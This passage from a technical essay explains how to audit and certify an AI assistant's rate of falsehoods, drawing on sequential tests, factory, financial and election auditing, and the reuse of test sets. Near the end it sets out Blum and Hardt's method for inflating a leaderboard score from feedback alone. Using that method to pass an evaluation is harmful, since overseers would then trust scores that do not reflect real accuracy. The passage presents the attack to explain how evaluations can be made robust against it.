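Kaur's argument, like the rule of three, assumes that the trials are approximately independent. But benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles the first safely will probably handle the rest. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as approximate, but related errors always make a result of zero errors more likely at a given error rate, so that result is weaker evidence that the rate is low.

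Counting prompts instead of responses can obscure how often a model gives a bad response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per response, which is the one users experience.

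A campaign in which an expert adapts each probe to the last answer counts as one trial, however many messages she sends, but it can still be very informative. In one of the preprint's invented examples, a campaign would flag 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. This evidence is about whether the model is unsafe, so targeted searching can't replace random sampling to certify an error rate.

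The scoring rule has to stay fixed because changing it changes the rate being measured. A stricter rule, such as counting every falsehood instead of only material ones, flags more responses, which makes the event more common and easier to measure. A bound of 1% on all falsehoods is also a bound of 1% on material ones, but a tighter bound on material falsehoods requires separate evidence about what share of falsehoods are material.

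Changing the rule partway through is worse. Suppose checkers find one bad response in 299 and decide afterward that it wasn't material. If they would excuse any single borderline case this way, an assistant with a true error rate of 1% passes 20% of the time.

### Which rates direct checking can reach

Suppose a person needs half an hour to check a response properly. If the audit finds no material falsehoods, it takes about 150 hours, or four weeks of one person's time, to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 1,500 hours, nearly a working year, and 0.01% takes more than nine years. These are best cases, and an audit that allows for a few failures could easily need several times as long.

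Almost any certifier could therefore verify a 1% limit, and a well-funded one could verify a 0.1% limit. At 0.01%, human checking is feasible only for a few very important systems. AI graders could check enough responses, but a grader that wrongly flags one true response in 1,000 would produce ten false alarms for every real falsehood.

A small sample can't establish a strict limit on the error rate, even if every answer checked is correct. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on AI graders, labels a quantity "unsupported" if the sample is too small to establish the required bound even with the best possible result. Certifiers could adopt the same label. If all fifty answers checked on tax questions are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is still 5.8%, so a claim that the rate is at most 1% would be unsupported.

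Software engineers sometimes want failure rates far below any of these. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate of at most one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes instead to prove mathematically that most of the program can't fail and sample only the rest. No one has a comparable proof for open-ended answers about medicines or tenancy law, so auditors of those answers have to rely on sampling alone.

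## Setting the pass rule and the burden of proof

An auditor who finds one material falsehood in 100 responses hasn't shown that the assistant's true rate is below 1%, because the 95% upper bound is 4.7%. She hasn't shown that it is above 1% either. Small audits are often inconclusive in this way, so the certifier needs a rule for such cases.

### Who has to prove what

Statisticians call the starting presumption the *null hypothesis*, and it stands until the data are strong enough to overturn it. The certifier can presume that the assistant fails and certify it only if the upper bound on its rate is below 1%, or presume that it passes and refuse it only if the lower bound is above 1%. This choice also determines the burden of proof, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) manual for deciding whether radioactive equipment is clean enough to release.

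Presuming that a model passes makes most sense when an audit is used to accuse its developer. A regulator that wants to fine the developer, or shut down a service that people depend on, ought to have evidence that the model's rate of false statements is too high. Refusing a new version for lack of data can also do harm if that version corrects known mistakes, because users are left with a worse one. The EPA's Science Advisory Board has supported letting surveyors of contaminated sites presume that a site meets the release criteria until proven otherwise.

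The argument for presuming failure is that a certificate publicly states that the rate is below the limit, and its readers can't check the claim. The developer has the model and the money, and gains the most from the certificate, so it is reasonable to expect the developer to supply the evidence.

The two presumptions also create incentives for different sample sizes. The table shows how often an assistant with a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, would pass if the auditor accepts at most a 5% risk of wrongly overturning the presumption.

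| Responses checked | Passes if presumed to fail | Passes if presumed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | 98% |
| 100 | never | 86% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 15% |

If an assistant is presumed to pass, the developer of a bad one benefits from having as few checks as possible. If it is presumed to fail, it cannot pass with fewer than 299 checks, even if none of them finds a falsehood. The EPA manual describes the same asymmetry in surveys of equipment. Too little data leads surveyors to reject clean equipment if they presume it is contaminated, and to release contaminated equipment if they presume it is clean. Qian and Miltner (2018), in *On Abandoning Hypothesis Testing in Environmental Standard Compliance Assessment*, argue that water regulators should stop using such tests, partly because their samples are usually too small to detect violations reliably.

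Other EPA guidance notes that an analyst can report a confidence interval without presuming anything. A certifier should publish one, but she also has to decide what to do when it includes both 0.5% and 2%. She could call that result "undecided" rather than "failed", which is fairer to the developer, but she should still withhold the certificate. For the example certificate, the null hypothesis should therefore be that the true rate is 1% or more.

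### The chance of passing at each true rate

Under that null hypothesis, a false certification is a type I error and a false refusal is a type II error. With a fixed number of checks, a stricter pass mark makes false certifications rarer but false refusals more common, so reducing both requires more checks. In the agency's guidance on site surveys, EPA (2000), planners therefore set limits on decision errors first, then use those limits to work out how much data to collect.

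If an auditor checks *n* responses and allows at most *c* bad ones, an assistant with true rate *p* passes with probability:

> P(pass) = Σ (from i = 0 to c) of [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] × pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The audit's *operating characteristic curve* plots the probability of passing against the assistant's true falsehood rate, *p*. The table gives points on the curves for two audits, both with a 5% risk of certifying an assistant whose rate is exactly 1%.

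| True rate | 299 checks, none bad | 1,941 checks, at most 12 bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 82% |
| 0.8% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The smaller audit protects the public about as well as the larger one, but it often fails good assistants. Even an assistant whose rate of bad responses is a tenth of the limit fails it a quarter of the time. The larger audit is the smallest that gives an assistant with a rate of 0.5% at least an 80% chance of passing (allowing 11 bad responses in 1,818 checks gives slightly less than 80%). At half an hour per check, the larger audit takes about 970 hours, compared with 150 for the smaller one.

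Neither audit can reliably show that an assistant is below the limit when the margin is small. In *Frequent Technical Questions*, the EPA calls the corresponding range in a radiation survey the "grey region", where surveyors are more likely to make a wrong decision. An audit would need about 14,000 checks to give an assistant with a rate of 0.8% an 80% chance of passing. A developer who wants to pass the 1,941-check audit should therefore aim for a rate of half the limit or less.

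The certifier can let the developer choose between these audits. She publishes a list of pairs of *n* and *c* that all keep the risk of false certification at 5%, and the developer picks one before sampling starts. The developer loses most from a false refusal, so it can decide how much to spend on reducing that risk.

### Retries, domains and registration

The 5% risk applies to a single attempt. An assistant with a rate of exactly 1% has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, and a better than even chance in 14. Retrying can still be legitimate, because an assistant with a rate of 0.5% fails the 299-check audit 78% of the time.

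The certifier can allow retries by dividing the 5% risk among the attempts. For example, each attempt could use half of the remaining risk, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. In an audit that allows no bad responses, the first attempt requires 368 clean checks, the second 437 and the third 505, with each further attempt requiring about 69 more than the one before.

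Submitting many similar versions has the same effect as retrying. If a developer enters 20 versions that all have a rate of exactly 1%, one will pass on average, so the certifier should apply a single 5% limit to the combined chance that any of a group of near-identical versions wrongly passes. Private rehearsals are harmless as long as the official audit uses a sample that the developer hasn't seen.

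The risk of issuing a false certificate grows with the number of domains tested. Suppose the certifier tests ten domains separately, such as health and tax, and the assistant's rate is exactly 1% in each. There is a 40% chance that she issues at least one false certificate. To bring that down to 5%, she can test each domain at a 0.5% risk, which takes 528 clean checks per domain instead of 299.

A single certificate stating that *every* domain is below 1% needs no such correction. The auditor could award it wrongly only by passing a domain whose rate is 1% or more, and the test for that domain already limits the risk to 5%. But an assistant that meets the standard can easily be refused. One with a rate of 0.5% in all ten domains has only a 14% chance of passing ten separate 1,941-check audits.

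These calculations are valid only if the certifier settled the rules before seeing any results. She should register the definition of a falsehood, the sample size, the number of bad responses allowed, the domains, the number of attempts and the risk assigned to each. The register should be public and include failed audits. Otherwise a reader who sees a pass can't tell how many attempts it took.

### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

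Checking responses takes a lot of work, so an auditor would like to stop once the result seems clear. Ordinary confidence bounds aren't valid if she does this. Extending a sample just once, from 299 checks to 473, raises the risk of false certification to about 7.6%, and looking more often raises it further. If she recalculates the exact bound after every response and certifies the assistant the first time the bound falls below 1%, an assistant with a rate of exactly 1% has about a 17% chance of passing within 1,941 checks.

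Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured the same effect on simulated AI leaderboards in *Rank Confidence Sequences*. They checked the rankings of six equally accurate models 200 times as results came in. Rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the runs.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the Second World War, does allow the auditor to look after every response. She fixes two rates in advance, here 1% and 0.5%, and keeps track of how many times more probable the results are under the lower rate than under the higher one. This ratio starts at 1, and each response changes it:

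> clean response: multiply by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005
>
> bad response: multiply by 0.005/0.01, or one half

She certifies the assistant if the ratio reaches 20 and refuses it if the ratio falls to one fifth. These boundaries limit the risk of certifying an assistant with a 1% rate of bad responses to at most 5%, and the risk of refusing one with a 0.5% rate to at most 20%. Wald's formulas give boundaries of 16 and 0.21, which keep the risks within these limits only approximately. An assistant with no bad responses passes after 595 checks, and each bad response adds about 138 checks.

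This test takes an average of roughly 700 checks for an assistant with a falsehood rate of 0.1%, 1,500 for one at 0.5% and 200 for one at 2%. The fixed audit always takes 1,941. Some runs last much longer than average, so the plan needs a maximum number of checks. Refusing certification when a run reaches that maximum without a result can't increase the risk of false certification.

The upper boundary works because the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the assistant's rate is better than 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, his bets are fair, and if it is higher, they lose money on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), a gambler with fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* multiplying his money by 20. The auditor can therefore stop whenever she likes, without choosing a sample size in advance. *Bayes, E-values and Testing*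 (2026) also emphasises this advantage. Statisticians call a ratio like this an *e-process* and the resulting tests and bounds *anytime-valid*.

A gambler who stakes everything on there being no falsehoods reaches £20 after 299 clean responses but loses it all on the first bad one, so this bet is equivalent to the audit that allows no failures. One who bets on a rate of 0.1% needs 332 clean responses to reach £20 but can recover from a bad one. Khosravi and Huo average the winnings of several gamblers with different stakes, so the analyst needn't guess the best stake. The gambler may also change his bets as results arrive, as in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), provided he places each bet before seeing the next response.

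*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models on a fixed pool of questions. It checks the most informative questions first and fills in the rest with predicted scores, correcting for both choices. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than the methods it was compared with. But because the pool is only a sample of real use, the method widens its interval. With a pool of 10,000 questions and half of a 5% error budget allotted to this widening, it adds about 1.5 percentage points in each direction, too much to certify a 1% limit. For rare falsehoods, a certifier would do better to apply Wald's test to responses drawn directly from real use.

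### Filters that promise something about each answer

Some developers may offer a different kind of guarantee, based on a filter that withholds doubtful answers. In *FactTest*, Nie, Hou and colleagues (2024) set up a hypothesis test for each question, with the null hypothesis that the model can't answer it correctly. In one version, the filter has the model answer the question 15 times and scores how similar the answers are in meaning. It then releases an answer only if the score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets using questions the model is known to have got wrong.

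FactTest limits the share of *wrong answers that get through*, whereas a certificate limits the share of *responses that are wrong*. On one dataset, OpenLLaMA-7B, an older open model, answered 40% of questions correctly. FactTest's filter let through 4% of the model's wrong answers, within the 5% limit, yet 23% of the released answers were wrong. These figures imply that the filtered model answered only about a tenth of the questions. It gave far fewer wrong answers, but mainly because it declined to answer the rest.

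*Conformal factuality* filters the claims within an answer. The developer takes a calibration set of questions, splits the model's answers into claims and gives each claim a score. The filter deletes claims that score below a threshold, which the developer sets so that a chosen share of answers, say 90%, contain only true claims after filtering. An answer with no claims left counts as factual. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often left answers empty or useless. *Statistical methods for assessing the factual accuracy of large language models* describes a variant that deletes fewer claims by letting the error rate depend on the prompt, but then no single limit on that rate applies to every answer.

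The usual guarantee is also weaker than the certificate's, because it holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. A target of 1% requires at least 99 calibration questions. With 99 questions and no ties between scores, there is a 37% chance that the filter in use lets falsehoods into more than 1% of answers.

All of this assumes that the questions and answers in use resemble those in the calibration set. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most noticeably on maths problems. FactTest can be extended to a different mix of questions, but this depends on knowing how the mix has changed.

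Even a change in the model's settings can matter. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, using a related method that returns a set of options meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The sets included the right option 90% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings, but an average of 64% of the time when only the sampling temperature or the numerical precision differed.

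*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) describes a method that uses no calibration data. The system generates repeated answers to the same question, has an automatic verifier check each one, and releases a further answer only if an anytime-valid bound on the error rate is within a set limit. The experiments used a limit of 40%, far higher than any certificate would allow. At that limit, the stated rule needs at least 17 error-free answers to approve a question, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that every easy question was approved after an average of 9.3. At a limit of 1%, the same rule would need more than 32,000 error-free answers to a single question.

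The guarantee also depends on the verifier, and an AI verifier may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that learned evaluators can break the assumptions behind a statistical guarantee, so a system can appear certified while still violating its limits.

A certifier can still give credit for a filter that works by treating it as part of the assistant's configuration. She can sample the responses users receive after filtering, apply the same pass rule as for any other assistant, and publish the abstention rate beside the result.

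## What factory inspection, financial audits and election audits offer

Factory inspectors, accountants and election officials vouch for far more items than they can check. Some of their rules apply almost unchanged to a falsehood audit, but others work only because a crate of parts or a ballot box holds a fixed number of items, each with a definite right answer.

### Accepting and rejecting lots

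In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks a sample from a lot (a batch of similar items made under the same conditions) and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) shows how to protect the buyer through such sampling at the lowest inspection cost. Dodge and Romig later published tables for inspectors in the Bell telephone system.

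*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives an example of a factory whose lots of 1,000 pieces are normally 0.45% defective. The buyer will accept a 10% risk of passing a lot that is 3% defective. If a lot fails, inspectors check the rest of it and replace the defective pieces. The plans below all give the buyer the same protection.

| Pieces sampled | Defects allowed | Chance that a normal lot fails | Average pieces inspected per lot |
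|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |

The 170-piece plan is the cheapest because smaller samples cause so many good lots to fail that the extra inspections cost more than the reduced sampling saves. A certifier should likewise include the cost of false refusals when choosing between a 299-check audit and a larger one.

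Dodge and Romig also offered a limit on the average defect rate in the goods that reach the buyer. Under the 170-piece plan, lots that are 1.3% defective pass about 60% of the time, and the lots that fail are fully inspected and cleared of defects. The buyer therefore receives goods that are about 0.7% defective on average, which is the highest average for any incoming defect rate.

A certifier can't make that promise about a chatbot, because nobody can inspect and correct all its future responses if it fails. A certifier could make it about the service with 1,000 stored answers described earlier, because staff could check every answer and rewrite the false ones. A fixed collection also needs slightly fewer checks. If 10 of the 1,000 answers were false, a sample of 258 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none of them, so 258 checks that find no false answers can replace the usual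 299.

Dodge and Romig also assume that inspectors never miss a defect, which is more reasonable when checking the brightness of a lamp than when checking a claim about tenancy law.

### An acceptable quality level is not an upper limit

Bell engineers helped develop sampling plans for military supplies during the Second World War that evolved into a US military standard, MIL-STD-105, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). The final edition was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The department cancelled it in 1995 and referred buyers to a civilian equivalent, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (NOTICE 1), MILITARY STANDARD* (1995). The current international standard is the International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*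 (2026).

Both standards are based on the AQL, which stands for "acceptable quality level" in the military standard and "acceptance quality limit" in ISO's. It is the worst average defect rate that still counts as satisfactory over a long series of lots. The plans accept most lots whose defect rate equals the AQL. The example certificate aims for the opposite, so an assistant with a rate of exactly 1% should pass only 5% of the time.

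For an AQL of 0.1%, the smallest sample in the military tables is 125 items, with no defects allowed. A lot at the AQL passes this test 88% of the time, but a lot with 1% defective still passes 28% of the time, and a lot with 2.4% defective, 24 times the AQL, passes 5% of the time. A developer could therefore check 125 responses, find no falsehoods, and truthfully advertise that its assistant had passed inspection "at an AQL of 0.1%". To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is *at most* 0.1%, it would need to check 2,995 responses and find no falsehoods.

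For an isolated lot, the Department of Defense advises choosing a sampling plan by its *limiting quality*, the defect rate at which a lot has only a small chance, such as 5% or 10%, of passing. A certifier who audits an assistant once is in the same position and should state a limiting quality instead of an AQL.

The military standard also sorts defects by seriousness. A critical defect makes a product unsafe or stops major equipment from working, a major defect makes it much less useful, and a minor one hardly matters. Buyers can set a separate AQL for each class. A certifier could likewise set one limit for dangerous medical errors and a looser one for other material falsehoods. But the lowest AQL in the plans is 0.01%, and the department calls them unsuitable for defect rates measured in parts per million, so they don't make very rare errors easier to audit.

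### Tightening and relaxing inspection

AQL plans protect the buyer mainly by adjusting inspection over a series of lots. Under the military standard, inspection begins at a normal level and changes with the supplier's record.

| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject 2 lots out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | 10 lots in a row pass with few enough defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
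| Reduced to normal | A lot fails, the sample gives no clear result, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to suspended | 5 lots fail under tightened inspection |

After a suspension, inspection resumes only once the supplier has corrected the problem. Resubmitted lots don't count towards the switch to tightened inspection.

These rules make up for much of the weakness of a single small sample. If 1% of a supplier's items are defective, each lot has a 28% chance of passing the 125-item test, but there is a 97% chance that at least two of the first five lots will fail and trigger tightened inspection. ISO says the rules are meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer while limiting the buyer's risk from an occasional poor lot.

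A certifier who audits an assistant every month could adopt a similar scheme. After a failed audit, she might cut the permitted risk of false certification from 5% to 2.5%, which raises the minimum from 299 clean checks to 368. Good assistants would sometimes face the stricter standard too. An assistant with a falsehood rate of 0.5% fails the 1,941-check audit about 18% of the time, so it has a 22% chance of failing at least twice in five months.

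Relaxing inspection is harder to justify, because fewer than 299 checks can never support the example certificate, however good the assistant's record. The certifier could instead audit less often, as in the *skip-lot* procedure that ISO added in 2026, which lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots from a producer that has qualified. Random selection prevents the developer from knowing which months will be audited. But certifying a skipped month means assuming that nothing important has changed since the last audit.

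That assumption is weaker for software than for a stable production line. ISO intends its scheme for a continuing series of products made by one producer using one process. A new model version or system prompt is effectively a new process, so the certifier should return to normal inspection after such a change, even if the product's name stays the same.

### Sampling by the dollar

Financial auditors also count errors, such as when they test whether a company's staff followed an approval procedure. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, reproduced from a professional audit guide, gives an upper limit on the deviation rate of 1.0% if a sample of 300 items has no deviations and 1.6% if it has one. These limits match the exact bounds for a falsehood audit with the same sample size and error counts.

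Counting errors works less well when the question is how much money a ledger misstates. If a few invoices are for millions of dollars and thousands are for less than a hundred, an auditor who draws invoices at random will mostly check small ones. In *monetary-unit sampling*, she instead draws individual dollars, each with an equal chance, and checks the invoice each one belongs to.

In *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, Berger, Chiodini and Zenga give the chance of selecting an invoice as *nz*/*Z*, where *n* is the number of dollars drawn, *z* is the invoice's recorded value and *Z* is the ledger's total. If *nz*/*Z* exceeds 1, the auditor always checks the invoice. She compares the upper bound on the total error with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error she can accept, which serves as the threshold. If she finds no errors, the 95% bound is *Z* times the upper bound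 for *n* clean checks.

If a ledger totals $10 million and the tolerable misstatement is $300,000, or 3%, the auditor needs 99 selections, one for about every $101,000. She is certain to check any invoice larger than that, but has a 10% chance of checking one for $10,000 and a 0.1% chance of checking one for $100.

This sample allows for no errors, so auditors also plan for an *expected misstatement*, the amount of error they think the ledger probably contains. An auditor needs 157 selections to be able to accept the ledger after drawing one dollar from a wholly fictitious invoice.

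Most misstated invoices are only partly wrong. An invoice recorded at $10,000 that should be $6,000 has a *taint* of 40%. The *Stringer bound*, which auditors have used since the 1960s, gives partial weight to such errors:

> Z × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)t₁ + (u₂ − u₁)t₂ + …]

Here *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the exact upper bounds for zero, one and two errors in *n* selections, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the taints from largest to smallest. With 157 selections, *u*₀ is 1.89% and *u*₁ is 2.99%. If the only error is an invoice with a taint of 40%, the bound is about $233,000, and the ledger passes. Counting that invoice as wholly false would raise the bound to just under $300,000.

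Berger and colleagues tested the Stringer bound on simulated ledgers in which between 2% and 10% of entries were partly overstated. The nominal 95% bound was at or above the true error in 98.8% to 100% of samples, compared with usually only 86% to 94% for the ordinary bell-curve bound. The Stringer bound is therefore safer, but it is often so high that auditors reject sound accounts.

It can also fail badly outside the conditions it was designed for. Coverage fell as low as 68% when the simulated ledgers included understated entries and the calculation offset these against the overstatements. A falsehood audit shouldn't use offsets, since an unusually good answer to one user doesn't cancel a false answer to another.

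A simpler method avoids much of the excess caution. The auditor counts a dollar with a 40% taint as wholly false with 40% probability and as correct otherwise, then applies the exact bound to the number of false dollars. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, show that the actual confidence of this "all or nothing" method is never below the stated level and, in large samples, is closer to that level than the Stringer bound's.

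A certifier could use the same method for severity scores between 0 and 1. She would give a falsehood with a severity of 0.3 a 30% chance of counting as a failure. If 299 responses produced no failures, she could be 95% confident that the average severity was below 0.01. A random draw could decide whether an assistant gets its certificate, so she should set the random numbers before anyone checks the responses.

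Financial auditing also offers a way to weight by exposure, since sampling stored answers in proportion to their views is the same method as sampling invoices in proportion to their dollar value. Weighting by harm is more difficult because harm isn't known before the audit, while an invoice's recorded value is. The damage from a wrong drug dose also has no fixed limit, whereas an invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded value.

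Monetary-unit sampling also tends to miss understated amounts. An invoice recorded at $10 that should be $1 million will almost never enter the sample. Similarly, a certifier who sampled questions by their predicted harm could easily miss a dangerous answer to a question that looked trivial.

### Counting ballots until the evidence suffices

An election audit checks whether the announced winner really won. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials check randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until the evidence for the announced result is strong enough. If it never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot, and the full count determines the winner. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early and confirm a wrong result.

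The statistician Philip Stark introduced the approach. According to *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008), officials in Marin County, California, tested his method on a local ballot measure in February 2008, aiming for 75% confidence that a full hand count would give the same outcome. "Confidence" here means 100% minus the *P*-value of the hypothesis that the outcome is wrong. The starting assumption is therefore that the announced outcome is wrong, and the ballots must provide enough evidence to reject it. The example certificate likewise starts from the assumption that the assistant fails.

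One common version applies the previous section's sequential test to votes. Suppose the announced winner of a two-candidate race has 60% of the vote and the risk limit is 5%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5, each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, and the auditor again stops when the ratio reaches 20. If the announced share is right, this takes about 150 ballots on average, compared with nearly 3,800 for a winner with 52%. A smaller margin of victory requires a larger sample, as does a smaller gap between an assistant's true falsehood rate and the limit.

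The audit also benefits from a cap on how wrong each part of the count can be. For example, no candidate can have more than 500 votes in a batch of 500 ballots. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) explains that without a cap, a single unchecked batch could contain an arbitrarily large error, and the audit would need a very large sample. A certificate that counts responses as good or bad has a similar cap, since each response can add at most one failure, but a certificate that counted unlimited harm would have none.

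A certifier can adopt the rule of checking more responses when the evidence is weak, but she has no full count to fall back on, so she has to refuse certification if the audit stays inconclusive. If an assistant wrote ten million responses last month, checking them all at half an hour each would take about 3,000 working years, and the result would not cover the next month's responses. A paper ballot also shows the same mark each time someone examines it, but an assistant may give a different answer when asked the same question again, and experts may disagree about whether that answer is true.

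Financial auditors also treat their two possible mistakes unequally. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, notes that an auditor who wrongly suspects sound accounts would ordinarily do more work and correct the mistake. Wrongly accepting misstated accounts is a failure of the audit itself. Likewise, a developer who is refused certification can pay for another audit, but a false certification prompts no further checks.

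### Bringing AI into the audit

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines the weighted sampling used in financial audits with the early stopping used in election audits. A human auditor checks transactions one at a time, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. The auditor updates an anytime-valid confidence interval for the misstated share of the ledger after each check and stops when the interval is narrow enough.

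An AI system helps by predicting how badly each transaction is misstated. If the auditor knows the predictions are accurate to within a stated margin, she can use them to choose which transactions to check. Otherwise, the method compares the predictions with her findings as she works and gives them more weight when the two agree, so useless predictions receive little weight. The interval stays valid in either case because her findings determine it. In simulations, the auditor needed fewer checks when the predictions were better.

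An auditor of a language model could replace transactions with logged responses and use an AI grader's scores as the predictions. However, the simulations stopped once the interval was 2.5 or 5 percentage points wide, which is too wide to certify a 1% limit. They also covered a fixed set of transactions, so the results would apply only to the logged responses, not to future ones.

*CleanScore* (2026) applies finite-population sampling to an AI benchmark. It gives each audited item a score between −1 and 1 and estimates the average over the whole benchmark. One of its intervals is valid at any sample size and has a half-width of:

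> √(2 ln(2/α) / n)

At 95% confidence, a sample of 1,000 items gives a margin of error of 8.6 percentage points either way, and a margin of 1 point requires about 74,000 items. The paper acknowledges that such bounds can be too wide to be useful and also reports a narrower large-sample interval, though such intervals are unreliable when errors are rare. Auditing every item would remove the sampling error, but only for the questions in that benchmark.

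## Why fixed test sets lose their value

A fixed test set is a list of questions and reference answers that people reuse to test different models. It saves work, because someone has to research each answer only once, and it makes models easy to compare. But for four reasons, the score can improve over the years while the assistant misinforms its users as often as before.

The test questions may leak into a model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes published test sets and forum posts that quote them.

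A developer may also use test scores to choose which model to release. If it trains thirty versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest score, part of that version's lead is luck with those particular questions, even if none of the versions was trained on them.

Training on similar questions also raises the score. A developer can pay for thousands of new questions in the style of the test and train on them, but the model may not improve on the questions users ask.

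The fourth cause is that real use can drift away from the test, even if the developer does nothing. If people start asking an assistant more about its weak subjects, it states falsehoods more often, but a test with the old mix of questions still shows the old rate.

*Adaptive overfitting* means score gains that come from tuning to a reused test and don't carry over to new questions. It can happen even if the questions stay secret.

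### Why reuse breaks the error bound

Take a test of 10,000 true-or-false questions, drawn at random from a larger population. For a single model, chosen before anyone drew the questions, the score is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. For *k* models, all chosen beforehand, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives:

> P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

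Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of:

> ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

Since *k* appears only inside a logarithm, reuse seems almost free. The margin is 2.0 points for 100 models and 2.5 points for 10,000.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains why this reasoning fails in machine-learning competitions, where each result guides the next submission. If a developer's first model gets 7,012 questions right, the developer may build a different second model than they would have after a score of 6,950. The second model therefore depends on which questions happened to be in the test. The possible models form a tree, with a branch for every score the developer might have received, and the bound has to cover every model in the tree.

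Each submission can receive any of 10,001 scores, so 100 submissions produce up to 10,001¹⁰⁰ paths. Substituting that number for *k* in the formula gives a margin of about 21 points instead of 2. The margin now grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

### Raising a score from feedback alone

That is a worst case, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack that gets close to it without any knowledge of the subject:

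1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the sets kept.

In the 10,000-question test, each set of random answers that survives step 2 matches the answer key about 50.4% of the time. The vote combines these slight advantages, while most of the random errors cancel. After 10,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 71% on the test but only 50% on new questions. The formula for models chosen beforehand would wrongly imply that the test score was within 2.5 points of the vote's true accuracy.

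Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard that scored submissions on 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels. The leaderboard score grew more inflated as submissions accumulated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

Serious developers don't submit random answers, but one that tries hundreds of system prompts and keeps each change that raises the score is using the same kind of feedback, perhaps without intending to cheat.

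### Telling the developer less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a 5-point margin on a 100-point scale, the reported score can change only about 20 times, so there are far fewer possible sequences of feedback. The worst-case error then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

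In a second version, a submission has to beat the previous best by about one standard error. The attack biased this version's scores only slightly. Blum and Hardt also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and the rankings barely changed. This test shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest, but not that the contest needed it, since the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting.

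The Ladder works less well if a developer opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions required grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout*. The developer has an open practice set, and the organiser hides a second set, the holdout. When the developer asks for a score, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the model's scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. After doing this a set number of times, it stops answering.

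The number of queries can be enormous as long as few of them overfit. The number allowed to overfit grows at most with the square of the number of hidden questions, a restriction *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out.

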